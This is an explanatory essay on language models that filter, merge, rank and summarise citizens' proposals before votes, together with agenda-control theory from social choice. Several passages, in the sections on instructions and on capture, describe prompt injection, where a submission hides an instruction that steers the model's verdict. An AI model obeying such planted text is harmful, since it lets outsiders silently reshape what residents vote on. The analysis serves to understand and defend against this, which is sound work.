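# Language models as gatekeepers of what groups vote on: how they fail and how they are manipulated

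## How proposals reach a vote, and what language models do on the way

Many groups vote on proposals that their own members write. Residents vote on how to spend part of a city budget, shareholders on resolutions that other shareholders file, and members of online organisations on grants from a common fund. Before the vote, someone or something sets the agenda, meaning which proposals go to the vote, in what order and with what wording. Whoever or whatever does this is the gatekeeper. City officials and volunteer committees have usually been the gatekeepers, but in the past few years organisers have begun to give part of this work to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model that filters, merges, ranks or summarises proposals before people vote is a model gatekeeper.

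Language models are attractive here mostly because of the volume of proposals. Cambridge, Massachusetts, received over 1,300 ideas in one round of participatory budgeting, in which residents propose and choose public projects, and spent months cutting them to 20. Zambrano, Contet and colleagues (2025) give that figure in *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* and add that shortlisting is usually obscure, with committees meeting in person and choosing without well-specified objectives. Smaller rounds follow the same process. Upper Manhattan residents had submitted more than 100 ideas for $1 million of city money by mid-November 2026 and will vote on refined versions in the spring (Chaudhary, 2026, *West Harlem residents propose street beautification, park upgrades as participatory budgeting ideas*).

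### One budget vote, stage by stage

Suppose a city called Harbrook lets its residents decide how to spend €2 million. They submit 640 ideas. One comes from a wheelchair user who wants a ramp at Mill Lane, where a flight of steps is the only way down to the river path.

At submission, a resident's own words become a structured record with a title, a description, a place and a rough cost. A model may help by turning three informal lines into a complete form. Domingues, Neto and colleagues built a prototype that does this and tried it on real participatory budgeting data. This already changes the proposal's wording, though the resident can still object.

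The eligibility check tests each record against the city's rules, which require public land, a cost below €300,000 and a matter within the city's powers. A model may return a yes or a no with a reason. In Harbrook, the check removes 230 ideas and leaves 410. The ramp is a close call because the river bank might belong to the water authority, and the description leaves out who owns it. A clerk could phone someone to find out, but a model that has only the text must either flag the doubt or guess. If it guesses wrong, the mistake stays hidden unless an official rereads the rejections.

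Next, the model merges the 410 texts into 260 proposals by grouping those that ask for nearly the same thing and writing one proposal for each group. It combines the ramp with seven other ideas about the river path, mostly for lamps and benches, under the title "Improve the river path". Anyone who wanted only the ramp must now support the lamps too, and the ramp can reach the vote only if the merged text still mentions it.

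Harbrook's engineers only have time to estimate the cost of 60 proposals, so someone has to rank all 260. A model can score each one against written criteria, compare them in pairs or predict how many votes each would get. The engineers assess the top 60 and find that 24 are feasible. Those 24 are the shortlist, the proposals that survive screening and go to a vote by residents. The 200 proposals outside the top 60 missed the shortlist because of a ranking that most of the people who submitted them will never see.

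A summary then compresses each full file, often several pages with drawings and costs, into 60 words. Many voters will read only the summary. Finally, the ballot lists the 24 summaries in some order, perhaps in several languages, and a model may translate them or answer voters' questions. Each resident picks up to three proposals. Harbrook counts the votes using the greedy rule, which Zambrano and colleagues describe as the most common method. It funds the proposal with the most votes, subtracts its cost from the budget, and moves to the next, skipping any that the remaining money cannot cover. The status quo is the outcome that stands if no proposal passes, which at Mill Lane means the steps remain.

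Real software follows a similar sequence. In Consul Democracy's *Participatory budgeting 2026*, a demonstration of an open-source platform, projects are accepted, reviewed, selected, valuated and priced before the vote. Cities differ in the order, and some estimate costs before ranking projects.

### Instructions and submissions in one stream

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Software cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words, each with its own number), and developers first train the network to predict which token is likely to come next. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) explains that further training then shapes the model to do tasks such as summarising and to follow norms of behaviour. To answer a request, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds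 it to the text and repeats the step. The pick can involve chance, so the same input may produce different answers on different runs.

The prompt is the text that the model receives before it answers. For the eligibility check, Harbrook's staff would write a template once, with the task, the rules, a gap for the proposal, and a request for a verdict and a reason. Software would then paste each resident's text into the gap. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) described this arrangement in May 2025 for its consultation tool, which loads a template with instructions, inserts the responses, and splits them into batches if they are too long for one prompt.

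A clerk who gets the rulebook from an employer and the application from a stranger knows which of the two to obey. A language model receives both as a single sequence of tokens and has to tell them apart by cues within it, such as headings, quotation marks or special markers. Developers train models to respect these cues, and current models mostly do, but a model may still follow a sentence in the ramp proposal that reads like an instruction. Prompt injection is text inside a submission that a model treats as an instruction instead of as material to assess. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots* (Cisneros-González, Ondiviela García and Sánchez-Soriano, 2026) reports such an attack on a test system for municipal aid applications and attributes the weakness to the general design that administrations are adopting, not to any one country's system. When several proposals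 share a prompt, text in one can also affect the verdicts on the others.

### Where models already do this work

A model's power depends on how its output is used. The model advises if an official reads the output and then makes the decision. It drafts if someone can change or reject its text before it goes to others. It decides if its output takes effect without review. Most organisers describe their systems as advisory, but whether that is true is worth checking at each stage.

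The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, is the best documented drafting system. It uses group members' individual opinions to produce consensus statements, which express the group's shared position. Up to five people each write a short paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without talking to one another. One language model then writes a set of candidate statements, for example 32. A second model, trained on the preferences of earlier participants, uses each member's paragraph to predict how that member would rank the candidates. The software counts these predicted rankings as ballots under the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs. The group members then rank the top statements themselves and write critiques of the winner. The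 machine revises the statement, and the members rank again. The whole process takes about 15 minutes.

Across the study's 5,734 participants, people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and groups ended less divided than they began. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later discussion of the system, credits the simulated election more than any other part for the high approval. The simulated election also makes the drafting tool a gatekeeper, because it uses predicted votes to remove most of the candidate statements before members choose among the finalists, and no member sees what was removed. Generative social choice, a related line of research, adds formal guarantees of representation to this kind of scheme. The same discussion sketches how 1,000 residents might use the machine in 100 groups of ten, with the machine merging the groups' statements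 in two further rounds. Nobody had tested this, and a proposal could be lost in each added round.

On Polis, an online consultation platform, participants post short statements and vote on other people's. Statistical software then groups people who vote alike and identifies statements that have support across the groups, which requires no language model. More than 18,000 people took part in a Finnish consultation on Polis in 2024, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026). Language models write up the results afterwards. In Bowling Green, Kentucky, in 2025, they drafted a report on 3,940 ideas that some 8,000 residents had commented and voted on. The Recursive Public project of 2023, which Lazar and Manuali describe, came closer to setting an agenda. It collected views on AI policy through Polis, used a language model to cluster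 and summarise the arguments, and produced a list of priorities, one of which became the subject of the next deliberation.

The largest deployments are in public consultations. The Bertelsmann brief draws on an OECD collection of 50 cases of AI use in citizen participation from 22 countries. The most common use, with 15 cases, is analysing and summarising what people wrote. The UK's tool, Consult, first sorts responses by whether they agree with the government's plan. It then extracts topics batch by batch, merges similar topics into one list, rewords them neutrally and assigns each response to the topics that fit. According to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*, Consult had supported 38 live consultations in ten departments by 2026, and the government plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027. *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* (Horton, 2026)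 reports that the Department for Transport has its own tool, built on Google's Gemini models, for consultations that can bring in more than 100,000 free-text answers.

Officials, not voters, act on these results, and DSIT states that Consult makes no decisions. But the officials may be able to check only part of its work. According to Public Sector Executive's *Government AI Tool delivering efficiency improvements*, Consult sorted over 50,000 responses for a review of the water industry in two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours verifying the result. If those are person-hours, they come to about a second and a half per response, so the experts must have checked the themes or a sample and accepted the model's sorting of the rest.

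Grant administration offers a close parallel to Harbrook's eligibility check. Cisneros-González and colleagues report that by 2024 Red.es, the Spanish public body for digital transformation, had brought generative AI into its Kit Consulting grant programme. The system summarises each technical report that grant recipients submit and checks it for coherence, and an official then validates the result. The model's output is advisory, but the official may well start from its summary.

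In participatory budgeting, language models are mostly still in trials. Consul Democracy's *Open-source, LLM-powered Civic Assistant* (2025) is a project to add an assistant to the platform by the end of 2027, with pilots in several European cities. Developers in Brazil, who presented their work to users of the Decidim participation platform, use older clustering software to sort citizens' proposals into the government's official subject categories, then have a language model validate the result. Both tools are meant to help staff and residents, and neither is described as letting a model reject a proposal.

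Token-holder organisations, often called DAOs, are online bodies whose members vote with digital tokens, usually one vote per token. Turnout is often well below 10% of eligible members, and the proposals are long and technical, so software vendors have offered to place model-written summaries and digests of forum debates beside each vote. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) goes further and describes a system that reads a proposal, its forum discussion and market data, then recommends a vote and gives reasons. The system was tested on 3,383 past proposals but not deployed. A mistake could do more harm here than in Harbrook, because code often carries out a proposal automatically once it passes. Some of these organisations allow a period for objections first, but in others no official can step in between the count and the payment.

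The most prominent case of 2026 was in shareholder voting. Large investors have long paid proxy advisers, chiefly the firms ISS and Glass Lewis, to recommend how to vote at company meetings. In January JPMorgan's asset management arm replaced both with an internal AI platform, Proxy IQ, a move that Fortune (2026) called the first by a major asset manager. The platform analyses data from more than 3,000 shareholder meetings a year, gives recommendations to portfolio managers and manages the votes, according to *JP Morgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with Internal AI Platform, “Proxy IQ”* (2026). By that description, it advises one very large voter and shapes what that voter sees of companies' agendas, but does not change the agendas. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* points out that JPMorgan has published little about how the platform works. How often managers overrule it is also unknown. The political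 scientist who wrote that piece built an imitation from ISS's principles. Small changes in the wording of its instructions noticeably moved its recommendations, so whoever writes the instructions sets much of the voting policy.

### Random error, systematic bias and capture

A model gatekeeper can wrong the Mill Lane ramp in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

Random errors have no consistent direction. The model might reject a proposal for a ramp on one run and accept it on the next, or change its decision after a trivial rewording. Running the model several times and taking the majority decision helps. If a model wrongly rejects an eligible proposal 10% of the time, and the runs are independent, the majority of three runs will wrongly reject it only 2.8% of the time.

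Systematic bias is an error that repeatedly affects the same kind of proposal or person in the same way. A model might score clumsily written proposals lower or omit points that few people raise. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, of which 200 raise its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood; a summary may fold them into a vague heading or leave them out. Rerunning such a model produces the same omission, so finding the bias requires comparing outcomes across groups or changing one feature of a proposal while holding the rest fixed.

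Overall accuracy figures do not show whether a tool misses rare themes or common ones. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports a test of Consult on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Reviewers left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses, and the differences hardly affected which themes ranked highest. That is reassuring about the common themes, but a theme that three people raised could disappear without changing the ranking. Accuracy is also hard to judge because people disagree about which themes apply. In DSIT's own trial, which used the 2024 model GPT-4o, the tool matched a senior adviser's choice of themes 62% of the time. Two human labellers matched the adviser's choice 70 to 73% of the time, but agreed with each other only 62% of the time.

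Capture by an outsider happens when someone with no authority over the agenda deliberately steers the model's output. For example, a rival who wants the river money for a car park may tailor a submission to the model's biases or hide an instruction in it. The attacker chooses the direction of the error, and repeated runs give little protection because each one includes the planted text. A low failure rate in last year's tests is also weak evidence about this year, since the attacker can study the system and try again. Capture often exploits existing bias. A model that favours long proposals with official-sounding figures already helps certain writers by accident, and once a submitter learns of this flaw, they can exploit it on purpose.

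## What control of the agenda can achieve

An outsider who captures a model gatekeeper controls what people vote on, even though the votes stay free and the count honest. Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have worked out how much this control can achieve. They call whoever holds it the agenda setter, who can often write proposals as well as choose among them. Depending on the circumstances, an agenda setter can achieve almost nothing or almost everything. At the extreme, the setter can use a series of honest majority votes to reach an outcome that every voter likes less than the one they started with.

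### Three voters and four uses for a river bank

Suppose a panel of three Harbrook residents has to decide what to do with the river bank at Mill Lane. The city plans to build a ramp there unless the panel replaces it, so the ramp is the status quo. The alternatives are a playground, a café and a car park. The rankings below come from *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022), where the options are called w, x, y and z.

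| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | ramp (z) | car park (w) | café (x) | playground (y) |
| Voter 2 | café (x) | playground (y) | ramp (z) | car park (w) |
| Voter 3 | playground (y) | ramp (z) | car park (w) | café (x) |

Each voter ranks the options consistently, but the majority's preferences form a majority cycle, in which every option loses to some other option. Two of the three voters prefer the car park to the café, two prefer the café to the playground, two prefer the playground to the ramp, and all three prefer the ramp to the car park.

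Now suppose that a gatekeeper cuts the four options to a shortlist of two. There are six possible shortlists.

| Shortlist | Winner | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| car park, café | car park | 2–1 |
| café, playground | café | 2–1 |
| playground, ramp | playground | 2–1 |
| playground, car park | playground | 2–1 |
| ramp, café | ramp | 2–1 |
| ramp, car park | ramp | 3–0 |

The gatekeeper can make any of the four options win. The car park wins on only one shortlist. Drawing two options at random would produce that shortlist one time in six, but a gatekeeper who knows the rankings can choose it every time. The ballot would look fair, with two real options and a clear majority for one of them.

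A setter who proposes options one at a time can reach the same result even though the panel starts from the ramp. The setter first proposes the playground, which voters 2 and 3 prefer to the ramp. The setter then proposes the café, which voters 1 and 2 prefer to the playground, and finally the car park, which voters 1 and 3 prefer to the café. The panel follows its majority each time but ends with the car park, which all three voters like less than the ramp. The setter must also be able to end the voting there, because all three would vote to bring back the ramp if it were proposed again.

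### Majorities that do not look ahead

Majority cycles like the one these three rankings produce are close to the normal case once a decision involves more than one issue, as McKelvey (1976) showed in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*. Each possible decision can be drawn as a point on a map, with spending on the river path along one axis and spending on playgrounds along the other. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whatever lies nearer to it. If one point beats or ties with every other, the majority has a stable choice, but with two or more issues such a point almost never exists. McKelvey proved that without one, the cycle covers practically the whole map, so a chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other.

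McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extended the result to voters who care about more than distance. It assumes only that each voter's preferences can be represented by a continuous numerical measure and that no two voters share the same preferences over any region, however small. Under these conditions, a setter can design an agenda that ends almost anywhere, including at points that every voter likes less than some alternative.

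These theorems assume that the setter knows everyone's preferences, that voters choose the option they like better at each vote (called sincere voting), that they act on even the slightest preference, and that the setter can hold as many votes as the plan needs. In *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) kept the first three assumptions and asked how many votes the plan would take.

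Their answer depends on a circle called the yolk. A median line is any line across the map with no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. If all the median lines cross at one point, that point beats everything else and there is no cycle. Usually they don't, and the yolk is the smallest circle that touches them all. Its radius measures how far the group is from having an unbeatable compromise. Feld and colleagues show that a single vote can increase the outcome's distance from the yolk's centre by at most twice the radius. If the radius is 1, a setter who starts at the centre and wants a point 30 units away needs at least 15 votes. The proposals would also have to swing from one side of the map to the other in ever wider jumps, which voters would probably notice.

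A rule against large jumps makes moving away from the centre even harder. In one calculation, again with a radius of 1, no proposal may differ from the status quo by more than 6 units. At 10 units from the centre, one vote can then add at most about 0.6 units of distance, instead of 2. Moving towards the centre is easier and never takes more than two votes.

Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small relative to the spread of opinion in most groups, and to shrink as the number of voters grows. The danger is therefore smaller for a city of thousands than the Mill Lane example suggests. In a large electorate with a wide range of views, it tends to be hard to move the outcome far from the centre, and a setter who can hold only a few votes will end up near it. A setter can move the outcome more easily in a small committee.

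### Voters who look ahead

Voters who can see the whole agenda may change their votes to avoid the result it would otherwise produce. Suppose the setter has to announce in advance that the panel will vote on the playground, then the café, then the car park. At the second vote, voters 2 and 3 can see that the café would lose to the car park in the final round. Both prefer the playground to the car park, so they vote to keep the playground, which then beats the car park. The same agenda produced the car park when nobody looked ahead.

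In *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions*, Shepsle and Weingast (1981) analysed majority rule when everyone acts strategically. They concluded that the rules for constructing an agenda constrain which outcomes majorities can reach. One option covers another if a majority prefers it to the other and every option that beats it also beats the other. They showed that when the setter announces the full agenda in advance and voters look ahead, the setter cannot reach any option that the status quo covers.

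The ramp covers the car park, because it beats the car park and the only option that beats the ramp, the playground, also beats the car park. So no list announced in advance can take these voters from the ramp to the car park. The ramp does not cover the café, because the playground beats the ramp but loses to the café. A setter who likes the car park best and the café second can still get the café by announcing the café first and the playground second. If the panel rejects the café, the ramp will face the playground and lose. The first vote is in effect a choice between the café and the playground, and voters 1 and 2 choose the café. Voter 1 does so even though the café's opponent on the ballot is the ramp, their favourite.

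The status quo's place in the agenda also matters. Feld and colleagues point out that parliamentary procedure in Britain and America normally brings in the status quo at the last vote, so the final result has to beat it directly. At Mill Lane only the playground can beat it, so the setter has to settle for a third choice.

These limits hold for agendas in which the winner of each vote faces the next proposal. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* argues that agendas in Congress often have a different structure. The setter has more influence, even over strategic voters, once the analysis includes every type of agenda that common parliamentary practice allows.

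### A setter who adapts

Ali and colleagues changed one assumption and found that the setter regained almost all of its power. In their model, the setter announces nothing in advance. In each round, the setter looks at the current default, the option that will stand if nothing else passes, and chooses a proposal to put against it. The winner becomes the next default, and the default after the last round takes effect. The number of rounds is fixed and known. Voters look ahead, and neither they nor the setter can make binding promises.

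Suppose the setter is a city official who ranks the car park first, the café second, the playground third and the ramp last. We can find the outcome of three rounds by working backwards from the last one.

With one round left, the official proposes the option they like best among those that would pass. If the default is the ramp, only the playground can beat it. If the default is the playground, only the café can beat it. If the default is the café, both the ramp and the car park would beat it, and the official proposes the car park.

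With two rounds left and the ramp as the default, the official proposes the playground. Voters know that in the last round, the café will replace the playground if they accept it now, and the playground will replace the ramp if they reject it. They are therefore choosing between the café and the playground, and voters 1 and 2, who prefer the café, accept the proposal. If the playground is the default instead, the official proposes the café. Accepting it leads to the car park and rejecting it leads to the café, so voters 1 and 3, who prefer the car park, accept.

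With three rounds left and the ramp as the default, the official again begins by proposing the playground. If the voters accept it, the steps above lead to the car park. If they reject it, the ramp remains the default with two rounds left, which leads to the café. Voters 1 and 3 prefer the car park to the café, so they vote for the playground.

| Default | Final outcome with one round left | With two rounds left | With three rounds left |
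|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | playground | café | car park |
| Playground | café | car park | car park |
| Café | car park | car park | car park |
| Car park | car park | car park | car park |

The official gets the car park through the same steps that worked on voters who never looked ahead, but this time voters 1 and 3 support every step knowing what will follow. In the first round, voter 1 votes for the playground, their last choice, over the ramp, their first. In the second round, voter 3 also votes for an option they like less, choosing the café over the playground. Neither vote is a mistake, given what will follow.

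All three voters would be better off if they agreed to reject every proposal and keep the ramp. But voters 2 and 3 would break the agreement in the last round, when they could replace the ramp with the playground. Voters who foresee this have no reason to stick to the agreement earlier.

The result depends on a condition that Ali and colleagues call manipulability. A decision is manipulable if, for every option other than the setter's favourite, there is another option that both the setter and a majority strictly prefer. The Mill Lane decision is manipulable because the setter and a majority prefer the playground to the ramp, the café to the playground, and the car park to the café. Ali and colleagues prove that, for a finite list of options with no ties in anyone's ranking, the setter is certain to get their favourite from any starting point exactly when the decision is manipulable. The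 setter then needs at most one round fewer than the number of options, so at most three rounds for four options.

When the condition fails, the setter can get stuck. Suppose majorities preferred the café to both the ramp and the car park. Starting from the ramp, the official would end up with the café however many rounds there were, because nothing the official likes better could replace it. An official who could make a binding threat might still do better. If a majority also preferred the car park to the playground, the official could offer the car park first and threaten to offer only the playground if the panel refused. If the threat weren't binding, voters would know that the official would propose the café after a refusal, so a majority would reject the car park.

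Decisions that involve several issues are usually manipulable. In the map model with three or more issues, Ali and colleagues show that the condition holds for almost every set of ideal points, even if the voters nearly agree with one another and the setter wants an outcome far from theirs. It also holds whenever the setter's proposals can move payments or local benefits from one person to another, and in that case three rounds are enough under simple majority rule. With a finite list of options, the condition holds for only some sets of preferences.

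This result is consistent with the strong pull towards the centre that Feld and colleagues found. Ali and colleagues' setter also moves through a chain of options that each beat the one before, so each round can still add no more than twice the yolk's radius. A setter who faces a like-minded group may therefore need a very large number of rounds. The setter also needs a deadline. In earlier work that Ali and colleagues cite, the group can always reopen the question, and the setter is much weaker.

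### One proposal, take it or leave it

Many votes have only one round and one proposal. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies an agenda setter who wants as large a budget as possible and has the sole right to make a proposal. Voters either accept the proposal or keep the status quo. The setter may want a large budget for sincere reasons, as in the paper's example of a school superintendent who believes in the value of schooling.

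In a hypothetical example, five residents have ideal budgets of 70, 90, 100, 120 and 150 thousand euros for lighting the river path. Each dislikes overspending and underspending equally, so only the distance from their ideal counts. If anyone could propose a budget, the median ideal of 100 would beat every other figure. Instead, an official who wants a larger budget makes the only proposal, and the budget stays at 60 if it fails.

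The official can pass at most 140. The median resident, whose ideal is 100, finds 140 exactly as bad as 60, and Romer and Rosenthal count a tie as a yes. The residents who want 120 and 150 also vote yes, making three votes out of five. A proposal of 141 would fail because the median resident would vote no. An official who wanted only 120 could pass that instead, so not every official would propose 140.

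The official can pass more spending when the fallback is worse for voters. The most the official could pass would be 200 with a fallback of zero, 180 with a fallback of 20, and 110 with a fallback of 90. With a fallback of 100 or more, no increase would pass. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that voters can be better off when the official may levy some tax without asking them, a result they call seemingly perverse. If the official can spend 60 without approval, the most that can pass is 140, but if every euro needs approval, the fallback is zero and the official can pass 200.

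Romer and Rosenthal suggested that Oregon's school budgets could test the model. Each district could raise a certain sum without a vote but needed voters' approval each year to raise more. The sum allowed without a vote grew by 6% a year from a base tied to the district's 1916 spending. The base, and therefore the fallback, varied widely for reasons outside the current school board's control. The model leaves out turnout and assumes that the setter knows exactly what voters want. A real official who was unsure where the median lay would have to propose less than 140 to be safe.

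The steps at Mill Lane are a bad status quo for a wheelchair user, who may therefore vote for a €280,000 package that includes a kiosk just to get the ramp. That vote will then count as support for the kiosk.

### The power only to block

Some gatekeepers can keep a proposal from reaching a vote but cannot control what happens to it once they let it through. Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay analysed this weaker power in a 1983 article on legislative committees. In the simplest case, a committee decides whether to send a bill to the full assembly, which can then amend it freely. If the committee holds the bill back, the status quo stands.

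Suppose the status quo is still a budget of 60, the assembly's median is still 100, and the committee's ideal is 70. If the committee releases a bill, the assembly will amend it to 100, which is 30 away from the committee's ideal. The status quo is only 10 away, so the committee blocks the bill and the budget stays at 60. A committee that failed to look ahead might send up a bill for 70 and get 100. Any committee whose ideal is below 80, halfway between 60 and 100, does better by blocking.

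Blocking therefore preserves the status quo but does not let the gatekeeper choose what replaces it. It can also leave everyone worse off than a veto over the final text would. If the committee had that veto, the assembly could offer 79, which is closer to what each side wants than 60 is. A committee that can only block or release the bill cannot hold the assembly to 79 after releasing it.

*The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (1987) places more weight on the end of the process. It traces the power of congressional committees to the rules for proposing, amending and especially vetoing, and finds that the conference where the two chambers settle their differences over a bill is surprisingly important. Someone who can change the text after others have amended it has more influence than someone who can only hold it back at the start. In a consultation, a model that drafts the final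 text after residents have commented acts at that late stage.

Harbrook's eligibility check can only block proposals, so its wrong rejections are harder to correct than its wrong admissions. Engineers and voters can still turn down a proposal that the model wrongly admits, but a wrong rejection preserves the status quo unless somebody reopens the case. Anyone who prefers the status quo, such as a neighbour who dislikes the ramp, therefore has to get the proposal rejected only once.

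### The flying club

The best-known deliberate attempt to use this power on a real group took place in a flying club. Levine and Plott (1975), in *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, applied a theory of agenda influence to the club's choice of the size and make-up of its aircraft fleet, then tested the theory in the laboratory. Both belonged to the club, which was large, and had their own preferences about the fleet. According to *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), one of the two articles that came out of this work, earlier meetings had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about the rest. The club would meet once and decide by majority vote, and Levine and Plott had a chance to shape the agenda.

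Members can't vote on several hundred fleets two at a time in a meeting, so an agenda has to group them. Members might first choose the number of aircraft, for example, and then the types. Levine and Plott's theory is about these groupings, which determine the options members choose between at each step.

The Mill Lane panel shows how much the grouping of options can affect the outcome. Suppose the panel votes first between two pairs of options, with each voter supporting the pair that contains their favourite, and then between the two options in the winning pair.

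| First vote | Winning pair | Final winner |
|---|---|---|
| car park and café, or playground and ramp | playground and ramp | playground |
| car park and ramp, or café and playground | café and playground | café |
| car park and playground, or café and ramp | café and ramp | ramp |

Three ways of grouping the same four options produce three different winners. An organiser could give each group a sensible title, such as "commercial uses" for the car park and the café, and nobody would have reason to suspect the grouping.

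Levine and Plott cite the result of the club's vote and several series of experiments as evidence for their theory. They conclude that how alternatives are grouped has a major influence on what a group chooses, and that this influence is regular enough to model mathematically. The 1978 article is more cautious. It says that controlling a decision through the agenda alone appears possible within some range of circumstances, but that the limits of that range and the exact principles behind the effect were unknown.

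The club's vote is weak evidence by itself. The club met once, so nobody can know what it would have chosen under a different agenda, and the people who designed the agenda also cared about the outcome. The experiments are stronger evidence because researchers can change the agenda in a laboratory while holding preferences fixed. The flying club does show that two ordinary members with a theory could get the chance to try to influence a vote through its agenda.

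### When a model gatekeeper has this power

All the agenda setters described so far want something and know what the voters want. Ali and colleagues assume that everyone's preferences are common knowledge, and the official in Romer and Rosenthal's model knows every resident's preferences. Feld and colleagues note that a setter with incomplete information has considerably less power. The model that runs Harbrook's eligibility check has a set of rules and the text of a proposal, but it has no forecast of the vote, and nobody has given it a goal for the river bank. The theorems do not apply to it as it stands, but a bias, an operator or an attacker can supply what is missing.

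A fixed bias can affect a vote much as a crude goal would. Suppose a model scores proposals higher if they promise revenue, and so puts the car park and the café on a two-item shortlist. The car park wins, as it would if someone had chosen the shortlist for that purpose. A bias towards large construction projects might instead select the car park and the playground, and then the playground wins. In both cases the model changes the outcome without aiming for it, because it takes no account of how people will vote. The harm accumulates if fifty cities use the same model, because the same kinds of proposal lose their place on the ballot in all of them.

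Operators, meaning the people who configure the system and write its instructions, are closer to the setters in the theorems. They may well care about the result, and they can learn what voters want from polls, earlier ballots or the comments that residents have already submitted. Language models make this knowledge easier to get. The Habermas Machine already predicts members' rankings to find statements they will approve of. An operator with similar predictions could instead simulate the vote under thousands of possible shortlists and groupings, then pick the one that gives the operator's preferred result. Levine and Plott, by contrast, had to work out their agenda from theory. Predictions contain errors, so the control would be imperfect, but a modest advantage is often enough to decide a close vote.

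A system that revises its proposals after each vote also has the flexibility that Ali and colleagues' result requires. The Habermas Machine redrafts its statements between votes, but it runs few rounds and aims for approval, which should pull the statements towards the group's centre. Someone who secretly changed that aim would be in the same position as the official at Mill Lane. Software can even have an advantage over the official, because it can carry out a threat that a human setter would abandon if the operator publishes a fixed procedure that nobody can alter midway.

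An outside attacker has a goal by definition, and may easily learn the voters' preferences, for example in a token-holder organisation whose past votes are public. Attackers usually can't control the whole agenda, because they can write only their own submissions. At Mill Lane, though, getting the ramp rejected could be enough. The other three options still form a cycle, and whichever enters the voting last will win, so the car park needs only to come last. An attacker who misjudged the panel and removed the playground instead would make things worse for the car park, because the ramp beats both of the other remaining options.

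Agenda control is weaker when the vote concerns a single issue. If residents are only deciding how much to spend on lighting, and each of them likes a figure less the further it is from their ideal, there is no majority cycle. The median resident's ideal beats every alternative, however the votes are ordered or grouped, as long as it is on the ballot and people vote for what they prefer. A setter can still leave that figure off the ballot and offer 140 against 60. Extra rounds don't help the setter, because no higher figure can beat 140 once it has passed. A competing proposal of 100 would defeat 140, so the setter's power here depends on keeping others from adding proposals. The natural remedy is to let people add proposals without going through the gatekeeper.

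Merging proposals can turn a vote on one issue into a vote on several. Ali and colleagues point out that an agenda setter who faces a decision with only one or two dimensions gains by tying it to other questions, including those already settled in the setter's favour. Harbrook's merged river-path proposal is a package of this kind, whether or not anyone intended it. Residents who would have agreed about the ramp alone may now disagree about the package, and whoever decides what goes into it has more influence over the outcome.

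Unlike the voters in all these models, Harbrook's residents vote only once on the final ballot, so nobody can lead them through a sequence of pairwise votes. An official or attacker would have to influence the result through the shortlist, the contents of each merged project and the status quo that voters compare the projects with. Those are settled before the ballot opens, at the stages where Harbrook uses a language model to filter, merge and rank.

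## Filtering, merging and ranking proposals

Theorists of participatory budgeting have mostly studied the vote and assumed the ballot was already set. When Rey and Maly surveyed the field in *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023), they knew of one exception, *Shortlisting Rules and Incentives in an End-to-End Model for Participatory Budgeting* by Rey, Endriss and de Haan (2020). That paper starts with the ideas people have before they propose anything, so it covers the stages at which Harbrook uses a language model.

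### From ideas to a shortlist

The model has two stages. In the first, each person proposes their favourites among the projects they can think of, up to the limit of the budget. A shortlisting rule then selects a shortlist from the proposals. In the second stage, everyone sees the shortlist, including any projects they hadn't thought of, and votes for their favourites, again up to the limit of the budget.

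In the paper's main example, ten projects cost one unit each, the budget covers three, and five people take part. Suppose project 1 is the ramp at Mill Lane.

| | Favourites, best first | Can think of | Proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1, 4, 5, 10 | 1, 4, 5, 10 | 1, 4, 5 |
| Person 2 | 1, 2, 6, 4 | 2, 6 | 2, 6 |
| Person 3 | 1, 2, 7, 4 | 2, 7 | 2, 7 |
| Person 4 | 1, 3, 8, 5 | 3, 8 | 3, 8 |
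| Person 5 | 1, 3, 9, 5 | 3, 9 | 3, 9 |

All five people would put the ramp first, but only Person 1 has thought of it.

The nomination rule shortlists everything that anyone proposes, which here means every project except project 10. Each person then votes for their three favourites on the shortlist. The ramp gets five votes, projects 2 and 3 get two each, and the others get one, so the city funds projects 1, 2 and 3. This rule loses no proposals, but it doesn't shorten the list, and Harbrook's engineers can't estimate the cost of 410 proposals.

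The equal-representation rule caps the total cost of the shortlist at a chosen multiple of the budget and spreads the places among the proposers. Each further shortlisted project from the same person counts 1/n as much as the one before, where n is the number of people. With five people, giving one person a first project therefore outweighs giving the other four a second. If the cap is twice the budget, six projects fit, and the rule picks 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7. Everyone has at least one project on that list, but persons 4 and 5 have only one each because projects 8 and 9 tied with others for the last places and the tie went to the lower-numbered projects.

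The ramp, too, was shortlisted because of its low number. The rule counts only who proposed what, so projects 4 and 5 would have represented Person 1 just as well, even though everyone would vote for the ramp. Finding the best shortlist under this rule is also NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on every large case, so a city with hundreds of proposals may have to accept an approximation.

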